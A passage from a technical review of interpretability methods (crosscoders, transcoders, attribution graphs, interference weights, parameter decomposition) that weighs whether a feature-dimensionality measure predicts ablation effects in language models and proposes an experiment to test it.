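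The experiment also gives another reason why D_i depends on the dictionary. Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same layer about equally well but have different vectors because one was also trained to make the connections sparse.

### One dictionary for many layers

A crosscoder is the most direct tool for testing the tracking claim. It has one list of features for all the layers it covers, so an analyst can calculate D_i for the same feature in each layer.

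To predict a feature's dimensionality in the next layer, the analyst would also have to follow its neighbours. For example, "fur" and "wheel" might have opposite vectors of equal length in layer 4. If wheel's vector halves in length in layer 5 and fur's stays the same, fur's dimensionality rises from ½ to 0.8. Such changes are probably common, since Lindsey and colleagues found that most features fade on either side of a peak layer.

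The instrument is biased towards finding persistence, though, because it assumes one activation for all layers. It cannot represent well a feature that has been merged with two others at layer 5. If vector lengths exaggerate how widely features spread, as *fmxcoders* reports, a D_i calculated from those lengths could also look misleadingly stable. Training separate SAEs for each layer and matching their entries by which inputs activate them would provide a check. Neither approach tests the prediction claim unless the researchers also intervene on the features.

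### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Unlike an SAE, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It does this through a wide hidden layer in which few features are active at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

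They built a graph of the computation for one prompt at a time. First they replaced the MLPs with transcoder features. They then held the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their original values and added back whatever the transcoder had failed to reconstruct. The rewritten model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

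activation of s × (what s writes · what t reads)

where the inner product also includes the attention and residual connections between the two. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", for example, an 18-layer model continues with "DAG". Its graph has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote each word's first letter, and end at the output.

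A feature can also act through intermediate features. If feature s supplies 0.5 of feature t's input and t supplies 0.4 of the output's input, the path from s through t has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Adding up the strengths of all such paths gives the feature's influence on the output.

Ameisen and colleagues then ablated features and compared the effects with several predictors. Influence predicted the change in the output much better than activation strength did, and better than direct contributions, which ignore paths through other features. Between pairs of features, influence and ablation effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. This counts against the prediction claim, because even an accurate measure of direct connections missed effects that pass through other features, and D_i contains less information than direct connections do.

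The graphs are only partly faithful to the model. One layer after a change, the rewritten model and the real one responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over later layers. The rewritten model matched the size of the real model's response less well than its direction.

Cross-layer features can also hide the process that the tracking claim describes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in layer 1. This made the graph easier to read but removed an interaction in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another. Separate transcoders are better for testing whether dimensionality persists, because they show a feature's appearance in each layer separately.

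### Which overlaps have effects?

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), the low-confidence report on accidental weights mentioned earlier, treats the entries of WᵀW as weights between input and output features. In the toy model, the diagonal entries reproduce each input feature in the output, and the other entries are interference.

Under this interpretation, D_i is the share of feature i's total squared weight that is useful. The interpretation depends on the task. If a network has to turn "fur" into "dog", the weight between them is useful, but a formula that treats only the diagonal as signal would count it as interference. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap in size between useful and accidental weights in a toy model of this more general kind, with separate matrices for compressing and reading and 128 features in 16 dimensions.

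Ablation distinguishes useful weights from accidental ones. If removing a weight raises the model's error, the weight was useful. Training the same toy model from two random starts gave another clue, because the useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the accidental weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the ablation test to a trained one-layer transformer. They expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Each weight depends on how much the vector one part writes overlaps with the vector another part reads.

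The token "IN" had its largest direct weight to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths overrode this weight so reliably that it had only about a thousandth of the effect on the output that the token's most effective weights had, and that small effect was harmful. By contrast, the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text were sensible and helpful. The size of an overlap is therefore an unreliable guide to its effect.

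The token's position in the text reached a feature for line breaks both directly and through attention, and the two contributions almost cancelled, with a slope of −0.993 between them. The feature's largest positive inputs came from the direct path, so anyone who looked only at the direct weights would have wrongly concluded that the feature depended mainly on position.

When Turner and colleagues removed the 70 per cent of weights with the least effect on the output, the loss rose by only about 0.01 nats. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more at the same sparsity. This is the most direct evidence that even a complete table of overlaps is an unreliable predictor, since it omits which features occur together and which outputs are plausible in a given context. D_i compresses each row of such a table into one number, so it seems unlikely to do better across a whole network.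 However, the model had only one layer, and the researchers scored individual weights rather than whole features.

### Decomposing the weights

The methods so far start from activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the case for starting from weights instead, which is that training writes a network's mechanisms into them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with as few components as possible in use on any input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings. It uses very simple components and trains a function to estimate which ones matter for each input, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* explains.

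Each simple component reads along one vector, p_c, and writes along another, q_c. If a feature with vector v_i is active at strength 1, the component adds (p_c · v_i) q_c to the matrix's output. The p_c vectors give the directions in which the next step reads the layer, information that D_i lacks.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained the components to withstand ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible. About 10,000 of the 38,912 components ended up playing any role, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in the text. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when they weakened the unneeded components at random, and to 2.94 when they removed them entirely.

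They also tested one mechanism causally. Several attention heads in the second layer attended mainly to recent tokens, and one component of the query weights seemed responsible. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query components had very little effect. Analyzing the heads one at a time would not have revealed that they shared a mechanism.

The approach seems less prone to dictionary artefacts. When the researchers raised the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of features that transcoders used grew almost in proportion to their dictionary size.

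But many components labeled "unneeded" still affect the output when they are ablated in some combinations. In a search for the most harmful combination of supposedly harmless ablations, the divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable.

There is also a theoretical doubt about these methods, which assume that a network's weights are the sum of the weights for its separate mechanisms. Olah and colleagues give a case where this assumption seems wrong. If two features lie in opposite directions along the same line and the network must double both, a single weight of 2 is enough. Each feature takes up half a dimension but uses the whole weight.

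Researchers can use weight components to test whether a layer reads each feature along its own vector, which is one of the assumptions behind the prediction claim. The components don't identify the features, so testing either claim would still require a feature dictionary.

### How an intervention can mislead

Reconstruction error is the most obvious danger. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues used left 1 to 15 per cent of the variance unexplained, and removing this unexplained part from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average error of about 11.5 per cent. When it replaced the MLPs without correction, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. An analyst who swaps in a reconstruction and then ablates a feature measures the effects of both changes together. It's safer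 to subtract the feature from the real activations and leave the error in place.

The features may also be artefacts of the dictionary, and a recognisable meaning is weak evidence against this. Farnik and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that SAE features from transformers with random weights scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained ones.

Deep SAEs raise a related doubt about D_i's assumption that activations are sums of feature vectors. They have one or two ordinary layers on each side of the sparse layer, so a feature's contribution to the reconstruction passes through further nonlinear steps and may not have a fixed direction. On the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, features from deep SAEs scored at least as well on automated interpretability tests as those from a standard SAE with the same number of entries. If activations were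 simply sums of feature vectors, one might expect the extra layers to jumble the features. However, these layers may only group features and separate them again, and the scores are hard to compare because the deep SAEs had many more entries that never activated. Still, a method can evidently find interpretable features without assuming the sum, so D_i's assumption needs its own evidence, such as an intervention whose effects add up as the formula requires.

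Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. Suppose a feature with strength a = 1 adds a to an output, and a later neuron adds ReLU(1 − a). Ablating the feature sets a to 0, which raises the neuron's contribution from 0 to 1, so the output stays at 1. The feature appears to do nothing, although it normally supplies the whole output. Holding the later neuron at its original value of 0 would reveal the ablation's direct effect of −1 on the output.

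Cancellation has the opposite effect. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that two components may push the output in opposite directions, so removing either one changes the output but removing both does not. Redundancy is also a problem. If a neuron computes the OR of two features that are both on, ablating either one has no effect, but ablating both turns the neuron off.

Normalisation can make a change to one feature affect another, even when each has a whole dimension. If two perpendicular features have strengths 3 and 4, their activation vector has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives the second feature a strength of 0.8. If a researcher removes the first feature before rescaling, the second feature's rescaled strength rises to 1.

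### A proposed test

The proposed design below would test whether D_i at one layer predicts the effect of changing feature i, and whether it does so better than simpler measures.

The experimenters would train SAEs on the residual stream of a small open-weight language model at one layer, using several random initializations and two dictionary sizes, and keep only the features that recur across these dictionaries. Most of the tools already exist. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes an open-source library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models.

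The experimenters would scale all the dictionary vectors to length 1, calculate D_i for each feature, and check how much the values vary. With 32,768 entries in 512 dimensions, the average D_i can't exceed 0.016, and random directions would all have values very close to that. If the real dictionary's values are clustered as tightly, D_i can't predict differences between features, and the experiment should stop there.

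To ablate each feature, the experimenters should subtract the same amount t along its vector, on tokens where its activation is at least t, because setting features to zero would remove more from strong features than from weak ones. A second run that does set them to zero would show whether the results depend on this choice.

At the layer where D_i is measured, the readout of feature k along its own vector changes by −t cos θ_ik. The squared changes add up to t²/D_i, and feature i accounts for t² of that, so D_i is feature i's share of the total squared change. This holds by definition at that layer, so only later layers provide a test. The experimenters would match features across layers with a crosscoder, check the matches with separate SAEs, and measure the same share at each later layer. If later layers preserve the features and their geometry, the share should stay close to D_i.

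They would measure the change in output as the KL divergence between the original and altered next-token probabilities. This divergence grows roughly as the square of a small change, so they would compare its square root. If the toy model's formula extends to this case, the square root should be proportional to 1/√D_i, and a feature with D_i = 0.01 should move the output twice as far as one with D_i = 0.04.

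The rival predictors are feature norm, activation frequency and the full interference matrix. The dictionary vectors all have length 1, so the norm has to come from a feature's typical activation strength. The matrix predicts a signed change for every later feature. For outputs, the matrix can predict a new feature's effect from the measured effects of the features that overlap with it. The gradient of the output along v_i, which includes all the later layers, would serve as a reference for how predictable the effects are.

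To detect a correlation of 0.1 between D_i and the output effect after accounting for norm and frequency, the experimenters would need about 800 independent features. Related features aren't independent, so 2,000 would be safer. They should fit the predictors on half of the features and test them on the other half, then repeat the experiment with random weights in the later layers.

| Result | What it would mean |
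|---|---|
| The share of the change that falls on the feature stays close to D_i over several layers, in every dictionary | Supports the tracking claim |
| The share follows D_i for one layer and then diverges | Supports tracking only between neighbouring layers |
| Matched features respond, but the share is unrelated to D_i | Refutes the tracking claim for that network |
| D_i improves predictions of output effects beyond norm and frequency, in the expected direction | Supports the prediction claim |
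| The full matrix predicts output effects, but D_i adds nothing to norm and frequency | Refutes the prediction claim for D_i, though not for one-layer geometry in general |
| Only the gradient predicts output effects | Refutes the prediction claim for one-layer geometry as well |
| Not even the gradient predicts them | Inconclusive, because the changes may be too large or later layers may compensate |

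A result that appears with only one dictionary should count as an artefact. If D_i does equally well with random later layers, its success would be real but would come from the layer's geometry alone, not from anything the later layers learned.

The fifth result seems the most likely. Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks can depend on the signs that D_i removes, and in the tiny language model, overlaps of the same size can have very different effects. The sixth result is also quite possible.

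Of the intervention studies described above, the one by Ameisen and colleagues comes closest to this design. They ablated features in a deep model and compared how well graph influence, direct contributions and activation strength predicted the effects on later features and on the output. They did not include feature dimensionality. The experiments described above therefore don't show how D_i compares with these predictors, though another study may have tested it.
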